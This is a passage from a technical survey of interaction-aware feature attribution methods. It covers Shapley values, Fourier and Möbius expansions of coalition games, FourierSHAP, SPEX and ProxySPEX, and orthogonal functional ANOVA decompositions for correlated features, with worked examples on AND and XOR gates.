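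The bike model with interactions used 20 groups of up to three features. It captured a strong interaction between hour and working day, since commuters keep different hours at weekends. The tree model used 50 groups of up to five features. *InstaSHAP* attributes much of the difficulty there to the overlap between altitude and soil type. But the eight-point gap also requires some features to combine non-additively, because an additive model can represent any sum of an altitude effect and a soil effect, however closely the two features are correlated.

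For the bird photographs, the additive models summed contributions from single image patches or from blocks of up to $3\times3$ adjacent patches. Even with the largest blocks, the model was 18 points less accurate at identifying species than ResNet-50, a standard network. *InstaSHAP* concludes that the network needs longer-range or higher-order interactions, but concedes that a better additive design might narrow the gap. It also describes the simplification in SHAP as throwing away at least 20 points of accuracy, which is only an analogy because the accuracy is that of a separate model. The network's own Shapley values still add up to its output for each photograph, but they don't show which patches interact.

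*InstaSHAP* is named after a training method that learns the conditional terms directly. The method fits an additive model to $v(S)$ over many inputs and sets $S$, using the Shapley regression weights. Each component depends only on its own features and contributes only when $S$ contains all of them. The equal split described above then turns the fitted components into Shapley values in one pass. On synthetic data with ten features, the method approximated Shapley values more closely than FastSHAP, whose network predicts each Shapley value from the whole input. The data suited the method because the features were correlated only in separate pairs, which kept the conditional terms at low order.

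## Fourier coefficients and the distributions they assume

The Möbius coefficients and the folded indices both need the value of every set of kept features. Fourier methods try to avoid this cost by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and searching for those. A Fourier expansion writes a function of bits as a weighted sum of parity functions. For a set $S$ of bits, the parity function is

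$$\chi_S(z)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}z_i},$$

which is 1 if an even number of the bits in $S$ are on and −1 if an odd number are. The number of bits in $S$ is the degree of the term.

Researchers apply this expansion to two functions. Some expand the model $f$ over its inputs, which must then be bits. Others expand the game $v$, where bit $i$ indicates whether feature $i$ is kept, so the features can be of any type, such as words or image patches. Both sets of numbers are called "Fourier coefficients", but they rest on different assumptions.

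### Expanding the model and expanding the game

The model's coefficients are

$$\hat f(S)=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{x}f(x)\,\chi_S(x).$$

The sum gives all $2^d$ inputs equal weight, as if the data consisted of independent fair bits. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) call the gap between this assumption and real data a "distributional mismatch". If the bits are independent and fair, $\hat f(S)\chi_S(x)$ is the functional ANOVA term for $S$. The AND gate has a constant of 0.25, degree-1 coefficients of −0.25 and a degree-2 coefficient of 0.25. At the input $(1,1)$ all four terms equal 0.25, as in the first example. Correlation in the data doesn't change these coefficients, because the formula doesn't use the data.

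The game's coefficients are

$$F(S)=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{T\subseteq D}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(T).$$

Here the equal weights apply to sets of kept features, so they are a coalition weighting. The reference distribution is already inside each $v(T)$. The interventional and conditional averages therefore have different coefficients, even though the formula is the same for both. For the AND gate at $(1,1)$, the results are:

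| Function expanded | Constant | Degree 1, each bit | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model $f$, any data | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Game, all-zeros baseline | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Game, independent fair bits | 0.5625 | −0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Game, interventional, $r=0.8$ | 0.6125 | −0.1375 | 0.1125 |
| Game, conditional, $r=0.8$ | 0.8125 | −0.1375 | −0.0875 |

A negative coefficient at degree 1 means that keeping the bit raises the output, because the parity function falls from 1 to −1 when the bit is kept. The constant term is the average of $v$ over all sets of kept features, not the model's mean output (0.45 at $r=0.8$).

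The first two rows match because, with an all-zeros baseline and an all-ones input, each set of kept features corresponds to one input. With any other reference distribution, even one of independent fair bits, the expansions usually differ.

### From Möbius coefficients to Fourier coefficients

To relate the game's two sets of coefficients, replace each $v(R)$ in the formula for $F(S)$ with the sum of the Möbius coefficients of its subsets. Each $m(T)$ then appears once for every set $R$ that contains $T$:

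$$F(S)=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{T}m(T)\sum_{R\supseteq T}(-1)^{|R\cap S|}.$$

If $S$ has a feature outside $T$, the inner sum is zero, because adding that feature to $R$ flips the sign and the terms cancel in pairs. If $T$ contains all of $S$, so does every $R$, and each of the $2^{d-|T|}$ terms equals $(-1)^{|S|}$. This leaves

$$F(S)=(-1)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|}},\qquad m(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

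The right-hand formula reverses the conversion. Both hold for any game, however it fills in removed features.

A Fourier coefficient therefore folds higher-order terms into lower ones, as the Shapley-style indices do. The Banzhaf interaction index folds them in the same proportions. It averages the discrete derivative of $S$ over all sets of the other features, with equal weight on each set, and equals

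$$B(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}=(-2)^{|S|}F(S).$$

The Banzhaf interaction index is $-2F(i)$ for a single feature, where it equals the Banzhaf value, and $4F(ij)$ for a pair. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversion table that uses the factor $-2$ for every order, which is correct only for single features.

Shapley values use only the odd degrees. In a random order of arrival, a feature in $S$ flips the sign of $\chi_S$ when it joins. The change is −2 if it is the first member of $S$ to arrive, +2 if it is the second, and so on. All positions are equally likely, so these changes average to zero if $S$ has an even number of members and to $-2/|S|$ if it has an odd number. Therefore

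$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

The two averages gave the AND gate the same Shapley values at $(1,1)$ because their expansions differ only in the constant and degree-2 terms, which don't affect $\phi_i=-2\times(-0.1375)=0.275$.

### Truncation depends on the measure

Under the measure that makes the Fourier terms uncorrelated, dropping all terms above a certain degree gives the best approximation of that degree in squared error. The error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, and adjusting the kept terms can only increase it. Under any other measure, the kept and dropped terms may be correlated, and adjusting the kept terms can then reduce the error.

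For the AND gate, dropping the degree-2 parity term leaves $-0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$. Ordinary least squares on data with $r=0.8$ gives $-0.05+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$. The slopes are the same, but the constant is 0.2 higher, because the bits match 90% of the time and the dropped term therefore averages 0.2 rather than zero. Each approximation is better under its own measure:

| Additive approximation of AND | Squared error, all inputs equal | Squared error, data with $r=0.8$ |
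|---|---|---|
| Parity expansion up to degree 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Least squares on the data | 0.1025 | 0.0225 |

If the bits are independent but biased, a small change to the basis keeps its functions uncorrelated. For a bit that is 1 with probability $p$, the function $(x-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, replaces $(-1)^{x}$, and the functions for larger sets are products of these. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) extends this to features with $k$ possible values, each of which has $k-1$ such functions. Correlated bits need a different construction because these products are then correlated.

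The bias changes how much of the AND gate counts as interaction. If each bit is 1 with probability $p$, the pairwise term accounts for a share $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of the output's variance. This share is a third for fair bits, 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 82% at $p = 0.1$.

Morales shows that the Shapley value splits each of these terms equally among its features, as it does with Möbius coefficients, and he bounds how much truncation can change it. The bound is the model's average error times a factor that grows with the size of the dropped basis functions at the input. These functions are largest at rare inputs, so a model that fits well on average can still give an explanation with a large error there. With $p=0.9$, dropping the pairwise term of the AND gate changes each Shapley value by only 0.005 at $(1,1)$. At $(0,0)$, which makes up 1% of the data, it changes each value from −0.405 to −0.81.

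Morales draws each removed feature independently, so his formula gives the usual interventional values only when the features are independent. For XOR at $(1,1)$ with $r=0.8$, it gives each bit −0.25, whereas the interventional Shapley value is −0.05.

### Low-degree fits to the game

The same rule applies to the game's expansion, with sets of kept features in place of inputs. Truncating this expansion gives the best low-degree fit when all sets are weighted equally. The Möbius coefficients of that fit are the Faith-Banzhaf index. Faith-Shap uses Shapley weights instead of equal weights.

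The difference can be large. In the earlier game, which is worth 1 only when all three features are present, the best additive fit under equal weights explains 43% of the variance of $v$ across the eight sets. But it gives 0.5 instead of 1 for the full set, which is the input being explained. The Shapley values, $\tfrac13$ for each feature, correctly add up to 1 for the full set, but their additive approximation has an $R^2$ of −0.90 across the eight sets, much worse than predicting the average every time.

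Papers on Fourier methods usually measure "faithfulness", which is this $R^2$ over uniformly random masks. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can score below zero on this measure. They use LASSO, a sparse linear regression fitted to random masks, as their additive baseline. SHAP's low score may be at least partly due to the weighting, because Shapley values are not designed to fit random masks.

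Random masks also mostly produce heavily altered inputs. For a review of 400 words, more than 99% of masks keep between 170 and 230 words. A high faithfulness score is therefore good evidence about texts with around half their words missing, but weak evidence about the effect of removing one or two words.

### How conditioning can destroy sparsity

A search for a few large coefficients can succeed only if the others are close to zero. The interventional average helps meet this condition because, by Bordt and von Luxburg's result, a term that uses $k$ features produces at most $2^k$ nonzero coefficients, a limit that doesn't hold for the conditional average.

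Let $f=x_1$, with four standard Gaussian features that all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, and explain the input $(1,1,1,1)$. The interventional game has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, $m(1)=1$. Under the conditional average, keeping $k$ of the unused features changes the expected value of $x_1$ to $k/(k+1)$. The values are 0, $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac34$ for $k=0$ to 3, so the coefficients among the unused features are:

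- order 1: $\tfrac12$;
- order 2: $\tfrac23-\tfrac12-\tfrac12=-\tfrac13$;
- order 3: $\tfrac34-3\times\tfrac23+3\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

Once $x_1$ is kept, the other features add nothing. Each of these terms therefore has a counterpart of opposite sign that includes $x_1$, such as $m(12)=-\tfrac12$. All 15 nonempty sets have nonzero coefficients. In general, a set of $k$ unused features has coefficient $(-1)^{k+1}/(k+1)$, which is never zero. With 20 features, a model that returns one of its inputs would have more than a million nonzero terms.

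The Fourier coefficients are also less sparse in the conditional game. All 16 are nonzero, while the interventional game has only two nonzero coefficients, a constant of 0.5 and a degree-1 coefficient of −0.5 for $x_1$. Many of the 16 are small, and the constant and degree-1 terms still explain about 82% of the variance across sets. A sparse method could therefore approximate the conditional game reasonably well but not exactly, and the largest terms of the approximation would include features that the model ignores.

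Conditioning doesn't always have this effect. For XOR, it removed the main effects that the interventional average had created. But a sparse model doesn't guarantee a sparse game under conditional averages, so anyone who uses these methods with them needs to check the game's sparsity separately.

### FourierSHAP

FourierSHAP, the method in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024), expands the model and then uses its Fourier coefficients to compute interventional Shapley values.

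The first step finds a sparse expansion of $f$. For a decision tree this is exact. If the root tests bit $i$, the tree equals

$$\frac{1+(-1)^{x_i}}2\,t_{\text{left}}(x)+\frac{1-(-1)^{x_i}}2\,t_{\text{right}}(x),$$

and applying the same formula to each branch gives the whole expansion. A tree of depth $h$ has no term above degree $h$ and at most on the order of $4^h$ coefficients. For other models, an algorithm queries $f$ at chosen inputs and estimates a fixed number of large coefficients. Gorji and colleagues justify this with earlier theory and experiments showing that fully connected networks on binary inputs tend to learn low-degree functions.

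The second step averages over a background sample. For each background row and each coefficient $\hat f(S)$, only the features in $S$ whose values differ between the row and the explained input matter. If there are $q$ such features, each receives $-2\hat f(S)\chi_S(\text{row})/q$ when $q$ is odd and nothing when $q$ is even, for the same reason that even degrees cancelled earlier.

In the AND gate at $(1,1)$ with $r=0.8$, correlation affects bit 1's attribution through the pair's coefficient. Bit 1 differs from the input in half of the rows. Its own coefficient of −0.25 contributes 0.5 for each of these rows, or 0.25 on average. The pair's coefficient contributes only for the row $(0,1)$, where bit 1 alone differs. It also contributes 0.5 there, and since the row makes up 5% of the data, this adds 0.025. The total is 0.275, the correct interventional value. If the bits were independent,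 the row $(0,1)$ would make up 25% of the data, and the total would be 0.375.

The fair-bit assumption thus has no effect on the result when the expansion is exact. When the expansion is approximate, the assumption can matter, because Gorji and colleagues measure the fit on inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of bits. They tested the method on three protein datasets and one on the tuning of graphics processors. The uniform measure is appropriate for Entacmaea, a protein dataset with 13 bits, because Ferrere and colleagues list 8,192 distinct rows for it, which is every possible combination. The processor dataset has 40 bits but only 241,600 rows, about one for every 4.5 million combinations, so a good fit on random combinations is weak evidence of a good fit on realistic inputs.

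Gorji and colleagues also compared the resulting Shapley values with those from Kernel SHAP, run with more and more samples until it converged. This test is more relevant because it uses the mixtures of rows that interventional values require. FourierSHAP ran 10 to 10,000 times faster than a regression-based version of Kernel SHAP. On neural networks, it was more accurate and 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLIFT, which needs access to the network's internal activations. It was also more accurate than FastSHAP at similar speeds in three of four settings. For tree models, the values were exact, but the speed advantage was smaller for deeper trees. Finding the expansion usually takes the most computation, so the method is most useful for explaining many predictions of one model.

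*SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* also computes a sparse Fourier transform of the model once and then reuses it. It applies this method to models of guide RNA efficacy, DNA repair and protein fitness.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) expands the game instead, so the inputs don't have to be binary. It replaces each removed word with a mask token, which is a form of single baseline. The method handles about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for software that lists every interaction.

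SPEX finds large coefficients without testing every set. It runs the model on a structured selection of masks, which sorts the coefficients into groups, and observes only the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then switches chosen features between kept and removed in all the masks, which changes the sign of the coefficient of $S$ if $S$ contains an odd number of those features. The pattern of signs over several such changes identifies $S$, and SPEX decodes it with an error-correcting code that tolerates a few wrong signs. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums of the other groups and repeats the process.

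Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly because noise affects them less than Möbius coefficients. If each $v(S)$ has an independent error of the same size, $m(S)$ adds up $2^{|S|}$ of these errors, whereas $F(S)$ averages all of them. However, converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients amplifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of five features becomes an error of 0.32 in their Möbius coefficient.

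On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods without interactions. With few features, high-order Faith-Banzhaf explanations were competitive, as expected, because they are the best fit of their order under the equal weighting used to measure faithfulness. In one example with 128 sentences, the top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

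Kang and colleagues studied a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which the researchers took as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is consistent with overfitting, but a degree-4 coefficient, like a folded index, includes shares of the interactions of larger groups, so these four words alone may not produce the effect.

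SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to learn five-way interactions among 100 features. Butler and colleagues reduced this number by roughly a factor of ten with ProxySPEX, which

1. runs the model on uniformly random masks;
2. trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks;
3. extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients with the recursive formula above;
4. keeps the largest, and refits them to the model's outputs if this improves the predictions.

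About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full expansion on the two tasks that Butler and colleagues checked. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. Running time fell about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for an image-and-text model, a smaller reduction than in the number of model runs.

Trees are suitable because large coefficients tend to be nested. Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the largest coefficients for 20 examples from each of two tasks and removed one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The researchers describe this as a hierarchy of interactions, but the Fourier basis can produce the same pattern by itself. In the three-feature game above, only the three-way Möbius coefficient is nonzero, yet all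 eight Fourier coefficients equal $\pm\tfrac18$, so the nesting would be perfect. The observed nesting is therefore better evidence for using trees than for a claim about how language models combine words. Trees performed poorly on simulated functions that were sparse but not nested.

The method works with other kinds of removal. To study attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues set the outputs of removed heads to zero and measured accuracy on history questions. At the same number of retained heads, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO. To study training images, Butler and colleagues defined $v(S)$ through a classifier trained only on the images in $S$. The version of ProxySPEX in the software library shapiq accepts any function that returns a value for each set of kept features, so users must choose the interventional average,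 the conditional average or a baseline before they run it. The library can also convert the result to Möbius coefficients.

### One-hot encoding and fictitious interactions

Methods that expand the model need binary inputs, so they usually one-hot encode categories, with one bit per category and exactly one bit set to 1. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* warns that this leads to "fictitious interactions" among the bits of a single feature.

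Suppose a feature has three equally likely values, A, B and C, encoded by the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively. A model returns 1 for A and 0 otherwise. A programmer could write it as $a$ or as $(1-b)(1-c)$. The two formulas agree on all valid inputs, but only the second has a parity expansion with a term above degree 1, which is a degree-2 term for $b$ and $c$ with coefficient 0.25. The difference comes from the five of the eight bit patterns that don't represent any category. A decision tree that tests $b$ and then $c$ computes the second formula.

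The interaction can also appear in the explanation of a valid input. If the value is B, so that only $b$ is on, the Möbius coefficients are:

| Formula | Average | $m(a)$ | $m(b)$ | $m(c)$ | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Interventional | $-\frac13$ | 0 | 0 | none |
| $(1-b)(1-c)$ | Interventional | 0 | $-\frac13$ | $\frac13$ | $m(bc)=-\frac13$ |
| Either | Conditional | $-\frac13$ | $-\frac13$ | $\frac16$ | $m(ab)=\frac13$, $m(ac)=m(bc)=-\frac16$, $m(abc)=\frac16$ |

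As with the engineered feature $x_3=x_1x_2$, the interventional result depends on the formula, while the conditional result is the same for both formulas but contains extra interactions. Neither average avoids both problems as long as the bits count as separate features.

Keeping or removing all the bits of a categorical feature together solves this problem. Under either average, the feature then has a single main effect of $-\tfrac13$ and no interactions. Morales's basis has the same advantage, since it assigns all the functions of one multi-valued feature to that feature. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* also works with whole categorical features and, unlike Morales's basis, allows them to be correlated.

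Summing the Shapley values of a category's bits can give a different result from treating the category as one feature from the start. If a Möbius term involves two bits of one category and one other feature, each of the three receives a third of the term, so the category gets two-thirds. It gets half if it is treated as one feature.

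## Orthogonal decompositions for dependent features

Parity functions are uncorrelated with one another only when the bits are independent and fair. Similarly, the terms produced by the interventional and conditional averages can be correlated with one another when the features are correlated. Statisticians have another way to write a model as a sum of terms, which uses the real joint distribution of the features. It sets a condition that the terms must meet and solves for them, instead of computing them as alternating sums of $v(S)$.

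### Hierarchical orthogonality

The decomposition again has the form $f(x)=\sum_S f_S(x_S)$. Hierarchical orthogonality requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of any proper subset of its features:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_S(X_S)\,g(X_T)\right]=0\quad\text{for every } T\subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g.$$

Equivalently, $\mathbb{E}[f_S(X_S)\mid X_T]=0$. A main effect must average to zero over the data. A pairwise interaction must average to zero among all rows that share a value of $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. The interaction then contains nothing that either feature could explain alone. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* traces the idea to Charles Stone in 1994. Giles Hooker restated it in 2007 as a constrained optimisation problem.

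The condition applies only between a set and its own subsets, so two main effects may still be correlated. The Möbius formula meets the condition when features are independent, but interventional and conditional averages can both violate it when features are correlated. For example, the conditional interaction for the model $x_1$ is a function of $x_2$ alone, and the interventional main effects of XOR don't average to zero.

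Chastaing and co-authors gave a condition in 2012 under which exactly one such decomposition exists for any function with finite variance. As Ferrere and colleagues report it, there must be a constant $C>0$ such that, for every way of splitting the features into two groups $S$ and $-S$,

$$p(x)\ge C\,p_S(x_S)\,p_{-S}(x_{-S}).$$

The condition requires every combination of values to be at least a fixed fraction as likely as it would be if the two groups were independent. The features can be strongly dependent, but the dependence must not rule out any combination. For the two correlated bits at $r=0.8$, the input $(1,0)$ has probability 0.05, compared with 0.25 under independence, so the condition holds with $C=0.2$.

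### AND, XOR and a single feature

At $r=0.8$, the bits match in 90% of the rows that have $x_1=1$. If the interaction is $t$ when the bits match, it must therefore be $-9t$ when they differ, so that $0.9t-0.1\times9t=0$. The main effects must be multiples of $x_1-\tfrac12$ and $x_2-\tfrac12$. Only one combination of such terms reproduces the AND gate:

| Input | Share of data | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Output |
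|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 5% | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 5% | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 45% | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

Among rows with $x_1=1$, the interaction averages $0.9\times0.05-0.1\times0.45=0$. The same calculation gives 0 for the other value of $x_1$ and for both values of $x_2$, which confirms the orthogonality.

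The interaction has a variance of 0.0225, and the two main effects have a variance of 0.0625 each. These add up to 0.1475, but the gate's output has a variance of 0.2475. The remaining 0.1 is twice the covariance of the main effects, which the condition does not constrain. The constant and main effects together equal the least-squares fit from the previous section, whose squared error was also 0.0225.

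For general $r$, the components at $(1,1)$ are a constant of $(1+r)/4$, two main effects of $\tfrac14$ each and an interaction of $(1-r)/4$. This interaction shrinks to zero as the bits become identical, while the interactions from the interventional and conditional averages move further apart.

The model $f=x_1$ already has the required form. Its constant is $\tfrac12$, its main effect is $x_1-\tfrac12$, and all other terms are zero. Since the decomposition is unique, $x_2$ has no main effect even when it is correlated with $x_1$. Ferrere and colleagues call the general version the exclusion property: if a model uses only the features in $S$, every nonzero term involves only features in $S$. Additive models also have no interactions, whatever the correlation.

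The terms at $(1,1)$ for the three earlier models are as follows, with the interactions from the two averages for comparison:

| Model | Orthogonal main effects | Orthogonal interaction | Interventional interaction | Conditional interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| AND | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

The orthogonal interaction for AND is halfway between the interventional and conditional interactions, but this is a coincidence. For $x_1$ it equals the interventional interaction, and for XOR it equals the conditional one.

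The orthogonal interaction can also be much larger in magnitude at rare inputs than at common ones. For AND, it is 0.05 at the inputs that make up 90% of the data and −0.45 at the remaining 10%. Someone who examined only typical rows would see almost no interaction.

### A Fourier basis for any distribution

For bits, Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit set of functions that meets the condition. They divide each parity function by the probability of the values it depends on:

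$$\psi_S(x)=\frac{\chi_S(x)}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)}.$$

Here $p_S(x_S)$ is the marginal probability of the values of the features in $S$. When we average $\psi_S$ over the data, this probability cancels and only the signs remain. For a pair,

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi_{12}\mid X_1=x_1]=\sum_{x_2}\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p_1(x_1)}\cdot\frac{\chi_{12}(x)}{4\,p(x_1,x_2)}=\frac{1}{4\,p_1(x_1)}\sum_{x_2}\chi_{12}(x)=0,$$

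because the two signs are opposite. If all inputs are equally likely, $p_S(x_S)=2^{-|S|}$, and $\psi_S$ is the ordinary parity function. If the bits are independent but biased, $\psi_S$ is a multiple of the biased basis function from the previous section.

When every combination of bits can occur, there is exactly one set of coefficients $\hat f(S)$ for which $f=\sum_S\hat f(S)\psi_S$. The functions $\psi_S$ can be correlated, so we can't find each coefficient separately by averaging $f\psi_S$, as we can with ordinary parities. We have to solve for all of them together:

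$$\sum_S G_{S,T}\,\hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\psi_T(X)],\qquad G_{S,T}=\mathbb{E}[\psi_S(X)\psi_T(X)].$$

For the two bits at $r=0.8$, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are ordinary parities with a correlation of 0.8. The function $\psi_{12}$ is $\tfrac59$ when the bits match and −5 when they differ. For AND, the equations for the main effects are

$$\hat f(1)+0.8\hat f(2)=-0.45,\qquad 0.8\hat f(1)+\hat f(2)=-0.45,$$

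so both coefficients are −0.25. The pair has its own equation, $\tfrac{1}{0.36}\hat f(12)=0.25$, which gives 0.09. At $(1,1)$ its term is $0.09\times\tfrac59=0.05$, as before.

### Results on six datasets

With $d$ bits, the full system has $2^d$ equations. Ferrere and colleagues therefore kept only terms of order one, or of orders one and two, and estimated the coefficients with Elastic Net, the penalised regression mentioned earlier. They trained random forests for the two classification tasks, and both boosted trees and neural networks for the four regression tasks. The fidelity $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the model's output that the truncated expansion reproduces:

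| Dataset | Bits | Rows | Highest order | $R^2$, trees | $R^2$, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea (protein) | 13 | 8,192 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 35 | 3,196 | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| SGEMM (processor tuning) | 40 | 241,600 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GB1 (protein) | 80 | 149,361 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 8,124 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| avGFP (protein) | 233 | 54,025 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

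The calculations took between a fraction of a second and two minutes. Ferrere and colleagues conclude that low-order terms capture much of the variance. The clearest exception is GB1, where these terms miss a third of it. The 0.97 for avGFP is also less impressive than it looks, because the tree model scored only 0.59 on its task, compared with 0.72 for the network. Ferrere and colleagues suspect that the trees had learned only simple additive effects.

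These datasets don't test the uniqueness theorem with dependent features. Entacmaea's rows cover every combination of feature values once, so its features are independent and the new basis reduces to ordinary parities. The other five datasets contain one-hot encoded categories, which rule out many combinations.

Truncation also weakens the exclusion property. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair bits, and $x_3$ equals their XOR 90% of the time, so all eight combinations occur. If the model is the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the full decomposition consists of a constant and an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the best fit with main effects alone is $0.1+0.8x_3$, which has an $R^2$ of 0.64 and attributes the whole effect to $x_3$, a feature the model does not use. A truncated fit can therefore have high fidelity and still assign effects to the wrong features.

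### Agreement with SHAP

Ferrere and colleagues also turned their terms into Shapley-style attributions by splitting each term equally among its features. For all six tree models, the ten most important features had values and rankings similar to those from TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP algorithm for trees. For the networks, they compared their local explanations with those from Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP, a faster method for neural networks, mostly at one random test input per dataset. They suggest that SHAP values may approximate an orthogonal decomposition even when features are dependent.

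The agreement supports using the truncated expansion as a quick substitute for SHAP when ranking features. It is much weaker evidence about interactions. For two fair bits, the Shapley values from the orthogonal decomposition equal the interventional ones for every model, at every input and every correlation. The interventional average adds the same constant to both main effects and subtracts twice that constant from the interaction. For AND at $r=0.8$ the constant is −0.2, which turns main effects of 0.25 into 0.05 and an interaction of 0.05 into 0.45. When we split the interaction equally, the shift cancels:

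$$0.25+\tfrac12\times0.05=0.05+\tfrac12\times0.45=0.275.$$

Two methods can therefore agree perfectly on each feature's attribution even when one gives an interaction nine times as large as the other's. Ferrere and colleagues also rescale the attributions in their comparisons so that the absolute values sum to one, which hides differences in overall size. On Entacmaea, the features are independent, so the methods must agree except for estimation and truncation errors.

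### Features with more than two values

The same team extended the basis to categories in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A feature with $N$ categories gets $N-1$ functions, each of which compares one category with the last. For a set $S$, let $z$ name one category other than the last for each feature. The corresponding function is

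$$\phi_S^{(z)}(x)=\frac{\prod_{i\in S}\left(\mathbf 1[x_i=z_i]-\mathbf 1[x_i=\text{last}]\right)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two features with three categories each need one constant, two functions for each main effect and four for the interaction. These nine functions match the nine possible combinations. Since each feature stays whole, its categories can't interact with one another as one-hot bits can.

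As a check, the team used two datasets, Car Evaluation and Nursery, that contain every combination of feature values equally often. The features are then independent, so the attributions should equal exact SHAP values. The largest mean squared difference from Kernel SHAP was 0.044, or a typical gap of about 0.2. The paper treats the results as confirmation, but such a gap would be large if the model's outputs are probabilities. Kernel SHAP used only 200 background rows, which may explain part of the gap.

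On larger datasets, the share of variance that main effects explained varied enormously:

| Dataset | Features | Model | $R^2$, main effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | Boosted trees | about 1 |
| Black-and-white MNIST digits | 784 | Neural network | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | Random forest | 0.45 |
| Dota2 | 113 | Neural network | 0.36 |
| Poker Hand | 10 | Transformer | 0.003 |

For Mushrooms, 86 functions reproduced the model's output almost exactly in 0.3 seconds, and odour was among the most important features, as expected. In Poker Hand, the value of a hand depends on how the cards match, so a single card gives almost no information about it. The transformer was 98% accurate, but its main effects explained 0.3% of the variance. Whether main effects and pairs suffice, as the paper claims they often do, therefore depends heavily on the task.

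With 5,000 functions, the method gave card ranks roughly ten times as much importance as suits, which fits the rules of poker. To make the attributions add up, the team took the part of the output that the expansion didn't explain and divided it equally among all ten features. This doesn't show which features produced the unexplained part. For the MNIST digits, searching for interactions among neighbouring pixels raised the $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.86 with 10,000 functions.

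### When combinations are missing

Suppose two bits are always equal. The input $(1,0)$ never occurs, so no positive $C$ satisfies the condition of Chastaing and co-authors. The model $x_1$ can then be written as

$$\tfrac12+a\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+(1-a)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

for any number $a$. All these versions reproduce the data, and every main effect averages to zero. Credit can go entirely to $x_1$, entirely to $x_2$ or to both in any proportion. The interaction must be zero at both observed inputs, because each value of $x_1$ now identifies a single input. Orthogonality therefore removes the conditional average's interaction of −0.5 but doesn't settle how to divide the main effect.

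The team's two papers resolve the ambiguity differently. The method for categorical features goes through the functions in a fixed order, from small sets of features to large ones, and keeps a function only if the earlier ones can't reproduce it. With identical bits, it gives all the credit to the feature that comes first. Elastic Net limited to main effects splits the credit equally because it penalises large coefficients.

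One of the team's own tests shows the effect of the order. The model was the sign of $x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$, and $x_3$ always equalled $x_2$. The method gave $x_3$ no credit, even though the model uses it. The paper presents this as the expected result, but swapping the two features in the order would have given $x_3$ the credit that went to $x_2$.

Missing combinations don't always cause ambiguity. If only $(1,1)$ is missing, then $(1,0)$ is the only input with $x_1=1$ and $(0,1)$ is the only input with $x_2=1$, so the interaction must be zero at both. It must then be zero at $(0,0)$ too. Every model of these three inputs has a unique constant and unique main effects.

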